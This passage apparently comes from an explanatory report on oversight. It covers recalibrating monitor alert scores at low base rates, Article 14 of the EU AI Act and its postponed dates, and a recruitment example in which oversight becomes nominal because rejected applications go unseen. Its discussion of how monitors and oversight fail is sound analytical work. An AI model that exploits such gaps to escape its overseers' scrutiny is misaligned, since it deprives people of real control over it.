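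Real attacks were also far more common in these records than in a working centre. Suppose software gives an alert a 90 percent chance of being an attack, in test data where half of the records are attacks. If only one alert in 10,000 is real, the chance is about 0.09 percent on the same evidence. A centre would therefore have to recalibrate the scores on its own alerts, and it may have few confirmed attacks to use. An AI company has the same problem when it tests a monitor on a set with many planted errors.

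### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 is still relevant because it sets out what an overseer should be able to do.

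Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and software shows a recruiter the best 50. The recruiter's position differs greatly between the two groups:

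| What the overseer should be able to do | The 50 applications shown | The 950 not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output | Can compare each score with the application | Sees no output to interpret |
| Notice a malfunction | May notice unsuitable candidates | Needs to open some rejected applications |
| Override a result | Can reject anyone | Can rescue someone only by finding the application |
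| Stay aware of automation bias | Can question a high score | Has to remember that an unseen applicant may be good |
| Stop the system | Can do so | Can do so, but sees no reason to |

The better reading of the article is that the system should regularly show overseers some of what it rejected. A recruiter who never sees a rejected application can hardly notice that the software is rejecting good candidates, and it is difficult to call that effective oversight. An employer might still claim to comply by providing a button that opens the 950 rejected applications, even if nobody ever presses it. That reading is possible because the article mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. Awareness of automation bias is a poor substitute for seeing rejected applications, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still not know which of the 950 deserved an interview.

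Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it is 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards meant to help developers comply. Those standards could settle the recruiter's case by specifying how many rejected items an overseer should see.
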